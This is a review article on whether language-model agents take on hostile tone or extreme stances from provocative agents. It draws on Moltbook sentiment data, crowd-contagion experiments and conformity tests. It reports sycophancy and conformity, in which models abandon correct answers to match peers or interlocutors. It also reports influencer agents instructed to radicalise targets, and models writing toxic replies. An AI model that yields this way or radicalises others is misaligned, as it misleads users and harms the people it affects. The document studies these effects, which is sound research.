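# Whether Language Models Adopt Extreme Positions from Provocative Agents

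## What provocation, sentiment, stance and belief mean for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a large amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from everything before it. It answers a question by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. An agent is a language model running inside a program that gives it a role, a history of messages and sometimes a memory or tools. Agents increasingly read and answer one another's messages. For instance, Moltbook is a social network whose members are autonomous agents. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) uses an archive of Moltbook with almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments.

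Suppose an agent on such a network posts that cities should ban all private cars and that anyone who still drives is a murderer. A second agent, the target, replies. Someone who asks whether the post won the target over could mean several things, any of which can happen without the others. The reply may be angry or calm. It may agree with the post. The target's answer to the question "Should cities ban private cars?" may differ from the answer it would have given without the post, and that difference may or may not outlast the conversation.

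### How an agent produces a reply

Before each reply, the surrounding program puts together a text for the model to read. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, write this text, for agent *i* in round *t*, as

$$c_i^{(t)} = \mathrm{Concat}(p_i,\; m_i^{(t)},\; q^{(t)},\; r_i^{(t)})$$

Here *p* is the persona, a character with traits and opinions that the prompt tells the model to play; *m* is the agent's memory of earlier rounds; *q* is the task; and *r* is the text this agent receives from other agents. "Concat" joins the four pieces end to end to form the context, $c_i^{(t)}$. The model then draws its reply at random according to the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations, $y_i^{(t)} \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid c_i^{(t)})$, where θ is the network's parameters, which are set in training and do not change during the conversation.

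So the post about cars reaches the target as more text inside *r*. The target has no stored number for its opinion on cars that the post could raise or lower. Older, rule-based simulations of opinion do have such a number. If a simulated person is at 3 on a seven-point scale and gives a quarter of the weight to a neighbour at 7, the next score is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 4, which the modeller can calculate before running the simulation. With language-model agents, as Chen and colleagues point out, the modeller has to let the agents interact and compare the outcome with a reference condition.

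The target's responses depend on tendencies from training, which differ between models, and on the text in its context, rather than on an opinion score. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a conversation extends the short character description at its start and may overwrite it, with the tone and subject of the exchange helping to shape the character. A quarrel in the context makes further quarrelling a likely continuation, whatever the topic.

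They illustrate the missing variable with the game of twenty questions. A person asks the model to think of an object and tries to guess it. If the person gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, because it never picked one. An agent's opinion is similarly undetermined until the agent writes it down. Once the opinion is in the context, a memory file or hidden notes, later replies can be consistent with it.

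### Three kinds of provocation

Hostile tone is a matter of wording, so even a moderate view can be expressed with insults. It also matters whether an agent is told to be hostile or is itself insulted. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studies the first case by giving debating agents friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. The hostile instruction tells an agent to stress-test positions in its next reply.

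An immovable extreme position is defined by its content and persistence, and an agent can hold one without being rude. Chen and colleagues build extremist agents whose prompt forbids them to change their views. These agents give the same extreme answer in every round, either 1 or 7 out of 7 on opinion questions, or defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Chen and colleagues also list a third property, that the other agents move more than the extremist does. This is nearly true by construction, since an agent that cannot move always moves less than one that does.

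Radicalisation is deliberate when an agent's purpose is to make another's beliefs more extreme. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) pair a target with an influencer, an agent instructed to do this. The influencer's tactics can be friendly, and include praise, emotional support and agreement. The paper calls it resonance when the influencer works on a belief the target already considers important, and persuasion when the target considers the belief unimportant.

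The post about cars is hostile in tone and extreme in content. The agent that wrote it may also be trying to radicalise others, but that depends on its instructions, which readers of the post cannot see.

Chen and colleagues use "extreme" to mean the end point of a scale, while Seckin and colleagues measure something closer to intensity: how important the target rates a belief, how much more warmly it rates supporters than opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it accepts violence. The belief can be as harmless as the view that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. A target could therefore become more extreme in Seckin and colleagues' sense without changing its position, for example by coming to accept violence in support of the same belief.

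### Sentiment, stance and stated agreement

*Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) defines sentiment as the positive or negative emotional tone of a text, and stance as how someone would answer a proposition. These definitions, written for human text, also apply well to a language model's output. In Burnham's example, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" has a positive sentiment but expresses a stance against Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" expresses a clear stance with no emotional cue, and could be written by an enthusiast or by someone who thinks Biden is the least bad choice.

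Sentiment and stance also need different inputs. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) defines sentiment as a function of the text alone, *Sentiment(T)*, so a program can label "I am happy" without knowing what it is about. It defines stance as *Stance(T, U | G)*, which also depends on the author, *U*, and a target, *G*, that the researcher must name in advance. (This target is a topic or proposition, not the target agent.) Sentiment can also be measured towards a named object, but it may still differ from stance. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes a message that is negative towards Mitt Romney and was probably written by someone who favours Barack Obama.

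For the car post, one proposition might be "Cities should ban all private cars" and another "Drivers are murderers". A reply may accept the first and reject the second. The labeller also needs background knowledge. Burnham notes that "Come and take it" signals support for gun ownership among American conservatives, but a labeller could not tell this from the words alone.

Stated agreement is what a model writes about whether it agrees with the message it is answering. Stance is about the proposition instead, so the two can easily differ. For example, a target can agree that cars kill too many people and still oppose a ban. Qian records three things about each reply in a debate: the agent's own label for its level of agreement, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree"; an outside model's judgment of how much agreement the text expresses; and the agent's current answer to the original question.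 He adds that none of these alone establishes an underlying belief.

Stance adoption is narrower than any of these measures. It occurs when the target's own answer moves further towards the provocative agent's position than it would without that agent. The comparison is needed because the target's answers may have favoured a ban all along, and because models sometimes change an answer when someone just repeats the question.

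### Sycophancy and conformity

An answer may change because of sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to what the other party appears to want or believe. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, set a stricter test with three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as an opinion or pushback; the model's response shifts towards it; and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, for instance because the model drops a correction it ought to make. Politeness alone does not count, nor does changing an answer because of better evidence. Their test concerns human users, but a message from another agent can also supply the cue.

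When a question has a correct answer, the test can be even more precise. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a model's echo of a false claim as sycophantic agreement only if the same model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, which excludes errors caused by ignorance. Whether to ban cars has no correct answer in this sense, so the target's answer has to be compared with the one it gives when nobody has signalled a preference.

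In ordinary use, a sycophant flatters for advantage. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, observe that the word assumes human agency and motivation. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) proposes "complacent" instead, arguing that models have no interests to advance. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the definitions above, which describe patterns of output and assume no motive. Inconsistent usage is a more practical problem. Seckin and colleagues use "sycophancy" for the influencer's flattery of the target, whereas most of the literature uses it for a model's yielding to a cue it receives.

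Conformity is moving to an answer because others hold it, without being given reasons. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, test for it with a deliberately trivial choice. They tell a model that it privately prefers an apple for decorating a room, that two colleagues said banana, and that it must now vote. They borrow a distinction that the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew for people. Under normative influence, a person goes along to win acceptance or avoid conflict, mostly where others are watching. Under informational influence, a person treats the others' opinions as evidence and may come to accept the answer in private too. Twenty agents calmly posting the same sentence might exert a good deal of pressure of either kind, whereas one agent shouting about cars exerts little.

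### Belief, and the objection from role-play

Whether a changed answer is also a changed belief depends on what "belief" can mean for a language model. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in using a modest definition based only on behaviour, under which a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks it directly about P. This is a weak basis for attributing belief on its own, because a model could consistently state P and still act against it.

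Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask for more. For each case, say a patient who may have kidney disease, they put 16 different prompts to a model, some asking for a probability, others for a decision or a bet at stated odds. They then suppose that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all the responses. For a yes-or-no decision *j* the supposition is

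$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z)$$

where logit(*x*) is log(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and the constants α and β belong to the particular prompt. If an observer can estimate *z* from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest, "belief" is a useful description of the model; if the answers scatter, it is not. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, apply standards to the inside of the network instead. An internal representation must meet criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before it counts as belief-like. Accuracy is hard to apply to a political opinion, but the other three still make sense.

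For this question, belief can therefore mean a stable pattern of answers and actions across contexts. A target believes that cities should ban private cars if it gives that answer under several wordings and in different settings, and if its votes, advice or spending are consistent with it.

Shanahan and colleagues object to treating any such pattern as the model's own belief. They argue that a dialogue agent continues a text in character and that there is no authentic voice behind the character, so "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, a concession about cars is a plausible next line in a scene where one party gives way, and nobody has changed their mind. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) notes that the same model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and, when playing Aristotle, assert the opposite. The paper therefore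 measures what a model outputs separately from what its internal activity marks as true, and it uses "belief" as shorthand for test results.

One reply to the objection draws on David Chalmers's notion of quasi-belief. Berger and Dung (2026) explain in *Mask or Mind?* that a system has a quasi-belief if attributing the belief helps to explain and predict its behaviour, whether or not it has a mind. Shanahan allows in a later paper, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between playing a role and the real thing. The 2023 paper had acknowledged that the distinction starts to look moot once an agent can send emails. But Berger and Dung also identify a difficulty for both sides: a good performance of a believer resembles a believer, so it is hard to tell them apart by behaviour alone, and role-play theories are often vague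 about what they predict.

The objection is strong against claims that a model has inner convictions, but much weaker against the behavioural sense of belief, which doesn't assume any. It does make it unclear whose belief has changed. Smolin and Wilder list the base model, one running instance with its particular context, and the persona as candidates, while Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties quasi-beliefs to the memory thread of a conversation. The targets in the radicalisation study by Seckin and colleagues play personas drawn from respondents to an American social survey. If one of those personas becomes extreme, the finding applies to that persona in that conversation. The same model may be unaffected under another prompt, and how the change could spread beyond the conversation is a separate question.

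### Four replies to one claim

The replies below to the post about cars illustrate these definitions. In each one, a single sentence gives the stance on a ban, and the rest sets the tone.

| Reply | Text | Sentiment | Stance on a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry rejection | "What a vile, stupid thing to write. Cities should not ban private cars." | Negative | Against |
| Calm rejection | "Thanks for this, I'm glad someone cares about road deaths. Cities should not ban private cars." | Positive | Against |
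| Angry concession | "I hate this post and your tone is disgusting. Cities should ban private cars." | Negative | For |
| Calm concession | "Thanks, I'm glad you put it so clearly. Cities should ban private cars." | Positive | For |

Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, call it a noticeable misconception that negative sentiment means "against" and positive sentiment means "for". An observer with only a sentiment score might make this mistake and read a calm rejection as support and an angry concession as opposition.

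Another observer might take a negative reply as a sign that the extremism has spread and a pleasant one as a sign that the target has resisted it. This observer would misread the other two replies, taking the angry rejection for adoption and the calm concession for resistance. Each tone occurs once with each stance in this set, so the sentiment score carries no information about stance under either reading. Tone and stance may well be correlated on a real network, but one would have to measure the correlation before relying on it. Ben Chaabane and colleagues treat their sentiment labels only as measurements of text.

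Stated agreement is a better guide, but it can still mislead. The target might label its angry concession "leaning disagree" because it is disagreeing with the insult, and its calm rejection "leaning agree" because it is agreeing with the concern about road deaths.

Even if the stance label is correct, the calm concession has several possible explanations. The target may have favoured a ban before it read the post. It may have adjusted its answer to suit a clearly angry speaker, or followed other agents in the thread who had already agreed. Persuasion by argument is the least likely explanation, because the post contains an insult and no argument. To tell whether the post changed the target's answer, we need its answer to the same question without the post. To attribute a belief to the target, we also need evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, such as whether it later recommends a new multi-storey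 car park when a city council asks it for advice.

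## Whether models take on the tone of hostile messages

Tone is the easiest of these outcomes to study on a large scale, because a program can score millions of replies from their text alone. In an early study, *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) had three models reply to 800 Twitter posts whose emotions ranged from happiness to anger. The sentiment of the replies correlated with that of the posts, at 0.370 for ChatGPT, 0.439 for Vicuna and 0.448 for Alpaca. The replies were still more positive than the posts, especially when a post expressed anger or disgust. Those models are long obsolete, but partial mirroring from a calmer starting point also appears in data from 2026.

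### How a program scores tone

The simplest scorers rely on lists of emotional words. VADER, one of the tools Bian and colleagues used, combines ratings of such words into a score from −1 to 1. If a target answers the post about cars with "I understand why these horrible deaths make you angry", the reply may get a negative score even though it is sympathetic. Newer classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. They process the whole text and output the most probable label, usually negative, neutral or positive.

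Such classifiers can differ enormously on the same material. Ben chaabane and colleagues ran four of them on 300 Moltbook records that people had labelled by hand, and compared the results using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of records on which the classifier and the human label agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The worst classifier agreed with the human labels on 39% of records, where chance would give about 32%, so its kappa was 0.107. The best, a version of the RoBERTa model trained on tweets, agreed on 84% and had a kappa of 0.759. The study uses the best classifier for its main results and warns that claims about recovery from negativity depend on which classifier is used.

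A classifier with 84% accuracy can still be wrong about many of the posts it assigns to a rare category. The chosen classifier labels about 80% of Moltbook posts neutral and 8% negative. If it mislabelled 5% of neutral posts as negative, then among 1,000 posts, 800 of them truly neutral, 40 of the 80 posts labelled negative would be neutral. This error rate is hypothetical, but a sample of 300 records can't rule out a similar one.

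A reply can also be negative without being hostile. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a scoring guide for replies to abusive users, which separates distress, such as harsh self-criticism, from hostility towards the user. A sentiment classifier would probably label both kinds of reply negative, though only the hostile kind takes on the user's tone.

### Negative posts on Moltbook and the replies to them

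In the Moltbook archive, which covers 27 January to 6 May 2026, 177,496 agents posted but only 20,309 commented. Negative posts received an average of 1.54 comments, about 3.6 times the average of 0.43 for neutral posts. Negative posts made up 8% of all posts but received about 24% of the comments.

Part of this gap may have little to do with tone. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) merged ten Moltbook datasets from the network's first month, including the archive that Ben chaabane and colleagues used. They found that 57.2% of the posts were machine-readable commands for minting and trading a token, with 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. A classifier would probably label such posts neutral, and few agents would have reason to answer them, so they would lower the average for neutral posts. Negative posts also don't seem to have an advantage everywhere. On Chirper, another network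 of language-model agents, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that 80% of the agents that post toxic content get slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts. This compares posts by the same agent, although toxicity is narrower than negativity.

Mirroring would show in the tone of the replies. Ben chaabane and colleagues paired each comment with its parent, the post or comment it answered, and counted how often each combination of parent tone and reply tone occurred.

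| Tone of the reply | After a negative parent | After a neutral parent | After a positive parent | All comments, whatever the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.67% | 17.37% | 11.34% | 19.61% |
| Neutral | 53.36% | 55.64% | 43.58% | 53.80% |
| Positive | 16.97% | 27.00% | 45.08% | 26.60% |

One study of Moltbook concludes from three tests that agents "neutralise" negativity. Fewer than half of the replies to negative parent messages are negative, more than half are neutral, and a positive reply to a negative parent is 1.496 times as common as a negative reply to a positive one. All three results are correct, but they would also hold if the agents ignored the parent's tone completely, because most comments on Moltbook are neutral and positive comments outnumber negative ones.

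Ben chaabane and colleagues shuffled the labels of the replies at random to break any link with the parent messages. In the shuffled data, 53.74% of replies to negative parents were neutral, compared with 53.36% in the real data, so a negative parent doesn't make a neutral reply more likely. However, the negative share is 10.1 points higher in the real data than in the shuffled data, and the positive share is 9.7 points lower. On balance, replies to negative parents shift from positive to negative, which is mirroring, even though most remain neutral.

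The link is weak overall. A standard measure of it is Cramér's V, which is 0 when the tone of a reply is unrelated to that of its parent and 1 when the parent's tone fully determines it. For a table with three rows and three columns,

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{2N}} = \sqrt{\frac{62{,}541}{2 \times 1{,}479{,}965}} \approx 0.145$$

where χ² measures how far the counts depart from independence and *N* is the number of pairs. The result is statistically significant, but with almost 1.5 million pairs even a trivial link would be. Classifier errors could bias V in either direction. Random mistakes would make the link look weaker than it is, while replies that quote the angry words of their parents would make it look stronger.

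Negative posts get more negative comments mostly because they get more comments overall, and less because the tone of the comments changes. A negative post gets 3.6 times as many comments as a neutral one. If the percentages in the table also hold for replies to posts alone, it gets about six times as many negative comments.

Negative replies also do not become less common as a thread goes on. Ben chaabane and colleagues report that 19.56% of first replies are negative, compared with 19.92% of later ones. Later replies are more often neutral (60.92%, up from 52.75%) because fewer are positive (19.17%, down from 27.69%).

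It is harder to tell whether tone carries over from one day to the next. The average sentiment of a day's posts correlates at 0.550 with that of the same day's comments and at 0.540 with that of the next day's comments. The study tested whether the next-day correlation was larger, as it might be if the effect were delayed, and found no evidence that it was (*p* = 0.581). The two correlations are nearly equal, so this result doesn't rule out that the influence of negative posts lasts overnight, but a topic that agents discuss for a week would produce the same pattern.

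A related analysis looks at the 10% of days when posts were most negative. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment was −0.0787 on those days and −0.0709 three days later, compared with 0.0112 over the whole period. Sentiment had therefore recovered about 9% of the way to the overall average in three days, which is slow for a network that is supposed to absorb negativity.

### Early hostility and later conflict

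Feng and colleagues measured something closer to hostility. They had a small OpenAI model mark a text as conflict only if it contained confrontational, insulting or offensive language aimed at someone else, so disagreement alone did not count. Conflict appeared in 3.6% of comments under posts without conflict and 13.7% of comments under hostile posts. It appeared in 25.9% of later comments when the first comment was hostile, compared with 11.1% when it was not.

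Yet the same paper describes agents as restrained. Most hostile comments received no reply, and the replies were mostly neutral. Agents' posts contained about as much conflict as those of human Reddit users, but their comments contained much less.

These findings are compatible because hostile replies can be uncommon and still be more common under hostile posts. About 14% of comments under hostile posts are hostile, so most agents don't retaliate, but that is almost four times the rate of about 4% under other posts. Sentiment follows the same pattern, with negative comments rising from 17.37% after neutral parents to 29.67% after negative ones. This relative increase is smaller, perhaps because "negative" includes ordinary gloom, such as complaints about software, that occurs without any quarrel.

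Feng and colleagues interpret the unanswered comments as "cold-shouldering", meaning that agents avoid a hostile interlocutor. But most comments on Moltbook go unanswered, whatever their tone. Nearly two-thirds of the posts in Feng and colleagues' data have no comments at all, and in the archive that Ben chaabane and colleagues used, first replies outnumber later ones by almost seven to one. To establish avoidance, a study would have to show that hostile comments get fewer replies than friendly ones of the same age and position in the thread. Negative posts attract more comments, which gives some reason to doubt that agents avoid negativity, at least in the broad sense.

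### Why the field data cannot settle the cause

The hostile posts on Moltbook were not randomly assigned, so a reply could match the tone of its parent for reasons other than influence. A post about a stolen password and a reply about the same theft may both count as negative because of their subject. Some communities may also be more quarrelsome than others, and 85.6% of the agents in the MoltNet data take part in only one. An agent that writes a hostile post may also insult people in the comments. About 5% of comments in those data come from the author of the post, so a small part of the apparent contagion could be one agent continuing in its own tone.

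*When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some leave the agent more latitude than others. An agent whose file tells it to be abrasive may write a hostile comment under any post. *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook* (2026) therefore models a comment's emotion from both the agent's persona and the post's emotion, whereas a table of parent messages and replies accounts only for the parent.

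Some accounts may not be autonomous. *When Agents Talk* reports that people bypassed the network's agent verification to run large spam campaigns. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour, partly by measuring how regularly an account posts, since a scheduled program posts at more even intervals than a person who steps in occasionally. Feng and colleagues summarise that work as finding that people initiated many of the viral phenomena. Neither they nor Ben chaabane and colleagues separate human influence from autonomous behaviour in their analyses of tone. Heavy posting does not establish autonomy, partly because a person can write the messages that a program posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, which suggests automation, but the study did not verify that all the accounts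 it studied were non-human.

The archives are also incomplete. MoltNet has more than 3.1 million comments from one month, while the archive behind the sentiment study has fewer than 1.5 million from over three months. If the missing comments differ in tone, the percentages for the whole network would be different from those reported.

### Experiments on the spread of tone

An experiment can remove most of these alternatives by changing only the hostile message. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), which also studies toxic content kept in agents' memory, describes a clean design. Several agents discuss the same opening post twice. The first agent to respond is toxic in one run and neutral in the other, and the remaining agents have neutral instructions in both. For each opening post *s*, the effect is

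$$\Delta\mu(s) = \mu\big(G^{\text{toxic}}(s)\big) - \mu\big(G^{\text{neutral}}(s)\big)$$

where *G* is the resulting discussion and μ is the average toxicity of the messages in it, leaving out those by the first agent. The exclusion matters because the toxic agent would otherwise raise the average by itself. Since the topic and the other agents' instructions stay the same, a difference that recurs across many opening posts would be the effect of the first agent's toxicity.

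Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, ran a broadly similar experiment on alarm in a simulated crowd. Each agent reads a description of its neighbours' faces, gestures, voices and movements. A language model, in most runs Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then chooses what the agent feels and what it shows to others. Unlike the earlier target's opinion on cars, each agent's mood is stored as two numbers between −1 and 1: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to agitated. At each step, the program moves the stored mood halfway towards the one the model proposes.

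For example, in a separate test of single responses, the model gave an anxious character who saw an alarmed crowd a valence of −0.60 and an arousal of 0.80. If the character's valence and arousal both started at 0, one step would take them to −0.30 and 0.40, which the study already counts as panic (valence below 0 and arousal above 0.35). For a stable character, the model proposed an arousal of only 0.37, so the stored value would need five such steps to pass 0.35.

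In the main test, 26 agents stood in a long line with four panicked agents at one end. The others spent 60% of their steps in panic when they could perceive every face, gesture, voice and movement, and 9% when Durupinar hid all of these signals. Both conditions used the same 20 sets of personalities, so the difference is good evidence that the signals caused the panic. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, because the program tells the model to update an emotional state based on what the agent perceives. Durupinar acknowledges that some contagion follows from that design.

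Durupinar also tested a scenario closer to provocation, in which eighteen agents had to hurry through a narrow gate and zero, two or four of them were angry provocateurs. In a crowd with disagreeable personalities, the other agents showed anger on 31% of steps with no provocateurs, 47% with two and 54% with four. In a crowd with average personalities, anger rose from 8% to 14%, and the agents mostly showed fear, which rose from 30% to 45%. A classifier with a single negative label would not separate anger from fear. The personalities are a few lines in the prompt, and when Durupinar deleted those lines in the test of single responses, the difference between anxious and stable characters practically disappeared.

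The result also depends on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, none of the agents outside the initial group panicked in any of 20 runs. But the four agents meant to start the panic showed alarm on only 3% of their steps, compared with 98% under Gemini. The other agents had almost nothing to react to, so the runs do not show how they would have responded to real alarm.

### Hostile text in an agent's own history

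A model can also copy hostility that the prompt presents as the model's own. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models impersonate 1,186 real users of X and reply to the same political tweets those users had answered during the 2024 American election. One version of the prompt gave only the user's political leaning. The other gave the user's name, biography and 30 past tweets, and presented the tweets as a demonstration of "your personality, tone" and style. The researchers scored the replies with Perspective API, which rates how rude or disrespectful a text is from 0 to 1, and counted those above 0.6 as toxic.

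When the prompt gave only the user's political leaning, every model produced few toxic replies. When it included the user's own tweets, toxicity increased, and Google's models exceeded the real users' rate of roughly 5%. The models answered the same tweet in both conditions, so a heated political thread alone did not make them abusive.

Some models wrote replies that were more toxic than the tweets of the users they imitated. Nudo and colleagues ranked each generated reply by toxicity among the 30 tweets in its prompt. Replies that matched the user's usual range would centre on the middle of that ranking, but most models' replies centred higher. Those from Google's models clustered at the very top, so many were at least as toxic as any tweet in the prompt. The models were imitating their own character's toxic text rather than reacting to an opponent. This could still matter in a long quarrel,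 where a target's first hostile reply becomes part of its own history and its next reply may imitate it.

Personas have a similar effect in a simulated forum. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) modelled a technology forum on the site Voat and found that giving the agents neutral personas reduced average toxicity by 46.7%. With their usual personas, the agents wrote opening posts that were more toxic than those of real users, and comments that were less toxic. The agents' comments were still 1.39 times as toxic as their opening posts.

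Developers can also train a model to reply calmly. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) creates training examples by rewriting users' messages to be blunter and more critical, then having a model write calm answers to them. The model's instructions are to acknowledge tension "without mirroring hostility" and to avoid sycophantic agreement with unsafe or manipulative framing.

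## Why a model changes its answer: instability, conformity, sycophancy and persuasion

If a target model that opposed a ban on private cars now supports one, the cause may be instability under repeated questioning, conformity, sycophancy or persuasion by argument. The model may also lean towards one side of the question, or towards agreement in general, so almost any discussion moves it that way. These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one part of the context.

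| Cause | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | The answer changes when someone asks again and no other agent is present |
| Conformity | The answer survives asking again, but moves to a position that others hold when the model sees their positions without reasons |
| Sycophancy | The answer follows the interlocutor's apparent view, whichever side that is |
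| Persuasion | The answer survives the sight of others' positions and moves when the model receives an argument that bears on the question |
| The model's own pull | The answer moves in the same direction whichever side the interlocutor takes |

### Asking again, with and without other agents' answers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested instability, conformity and, in part, persuasion on the same set of answers. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each separately answered the same 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, of which 1,040 had complete data. This gave 5,200 agent-question pairs, five per question.

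Each agent then answered again in three separate calls, all starting from its first answer. One prompt contained only that answer and a request to reconsider, another added the other four agents' answers, and the third added their answers and reasoning. Since every pair went through all three calls, Hao and colleagues could sort the pairs by what it took to change the answer.

With no information about other agents, agents changed their answers in 1,923 cases (36.98%), which is reconsideration instability. Of the 3,277 cases where the answer stayed the same, 960 (29.3%) showed what the paper calls strict conformity, meaning the agent switched to another agent's answer when the prompt listed the others' positions. In another 487 cases, the agent adopted another agent's answer only when the prompt included reasoning. In 1,687 cases, the agent never changed its answer. The remaining 143 cases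 fit none of these patterns, mostly because the agent switched to an answer that no other agent had given.

### Why the raw rate overstates peer influence

When the prompt listed the other agents' positions, 2,436 of the 5,200 answers changed, a raw rate of 46.85%. Of those pairs, 1,342 also changed when the agent merely reconsidered, and another 134 moved to an answer that no peer had given. The remaining 960, or 39% of the changes, meet the definition of strict conformity. An experiment that only showed agents their peers' positions might report that nearly half of them gave in to their peers.

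An obvious correction, subtracting one rate from the other, gives 9.87 percentage points (46.85 − 36.98). The counts show why this is much lower than the strict rate of 29.3%.

| | Changed after seeing positions | Did not change after seeing positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when asked to reconsider | 1,342 | 581 | 1,923 |
| Did not change when asked to reconsider | 1,094 | 2,183 | 3,277 |
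| Total | 2,436 | 2,764 | 5,200 |

The subtraction compares the two groups that changed in only one of the calls. There were 1,094 pairs that changed only after the agent saw positions and 581 that changed only when it did not, so the net difference is 513 pairs, or 9.87% of 5,200. The 581 cancel more than half of the 1,094. The strict rate ignores the 581, leaves out the 134 changes to answers nobody had given, and divides by the 3,277 stable pairs instead of all 5,200:

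$$\frac{2{,}436 - 1{,}923}{5{,}200} = 9.87\% \qquad\text{but}\qquad \frac{960}{3{,}277} = 29.3\%$$

Both numbers are correct. The subtraction gives the net effect, on how often a model changes its answer, of showing it its peers' positions. The strict rate is how often a model replaces an apparently settled answer with a peer's.

"Apparently" is needed because each pair had only one chance to change without peers. Some answers that stayed the same in that call would have changed in another. If one of them changed by chance in the call with positions, it could match a peer's answer and be counted as conformity. Hao and colleagues mention the opposite error: an answer that happened to change in the first call can't count as conformity, even if the peers would have changed it. A second call without peers would show how many of the 960 switches chance could produce. Chance is unlikely to explain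 the whole pattern, though, because instability is concentrated in certain pairs. Of the pairs that changed on reconsidering, 70% also changed after seeing positions, compared with 33% of the others.

### Effects of wording and model

The amount of instability depends on how the experimenter asks. Hao and colleagues compared two instructions on all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the prompt showed GPT-4o its earlier answer and told it to "answer this question again", 8.8% of answers changed. When the prompt said "reconsider" instead, 16.7% changed. Perhaps "reconsider" hints that the answer was wrong, in which case part of the measured instability is itself a mild form of yielding to a cue. (Both rates are lower than 36.98% partly because this test included questions on which the five copies had agreed.)

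The model also seems to change its answer less often when it can see its earlier one. Three fresh calls with identical prompts and no earlier answer disagreed with one another in 22.4% of comparisons, well above the 8.8% found when the model saw its earlier answer. An experiment on provocation should therefore show the target model its earlier answer either in both conditions or in neither.

The rate of changed answers varies even more between models than between wordings. On MMLU-Pro, 11.91% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74.07% of Qwen3-Plus's changed when no peers were present, with GPT-4o in between. These figures measure instability, not conformity. They also come from different sets of questions, because each set included only questions on which that model's own five copies disagreed (141 for DeepSeek and 337 for Qwen).

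Subtracting the rate of answer changes without peers from the rate with them can mislead, as Qwen's results show. Qwen changed its answer 47.83% of the time when it saw its peers' positions, about 26 points less often than when it did not, so the subtraction makes peer influence look negative. Yet Qwen adopted a peer's answer in 169 of its roughly 437 stable pairs (about 39%). Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers reduced Qwen's general volatility while also pressuring it to conform.

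### Corrections, errors and the number of peers

A change towards a peer's answer can be an improvement. In 349 of the 960 cases of strict conformity, the agent replaced a wrong answer with the right one. In 295 it did the reverse, and in 316 it swapped one wrong answer for another. When the agents changed their answers on their own, corrections outnumbered new errors by a larger margin, 727 to 452. Among the 487 pairs that moved only after reading reasoning, new errors slightly outnumbered corrections, 166 to 146.

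These counts partly depend on which answers the peers gave. Nearly half of the stable agents with a wrong answer had no peer with the right one, so they could not have adopted it. Hao and colleagues therefore limited the wrong agents to those with at least one correct peer and compared them with the agents that were right, adjusting for how many peers supported each agent's original answer. About 33% of these wrong agents adopted the correct answer, while about 24% of the right agents adopted a wrong one.

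In a separate test, Hao and colleagues showed 250 initially wrong agents invented answers from four peers. Agents corrected themselves more often when more peers were correct. The share who did so was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Going from zero to one correct peer kept a majority of three for a wrong answer, while the later increases also changed the balance of support.

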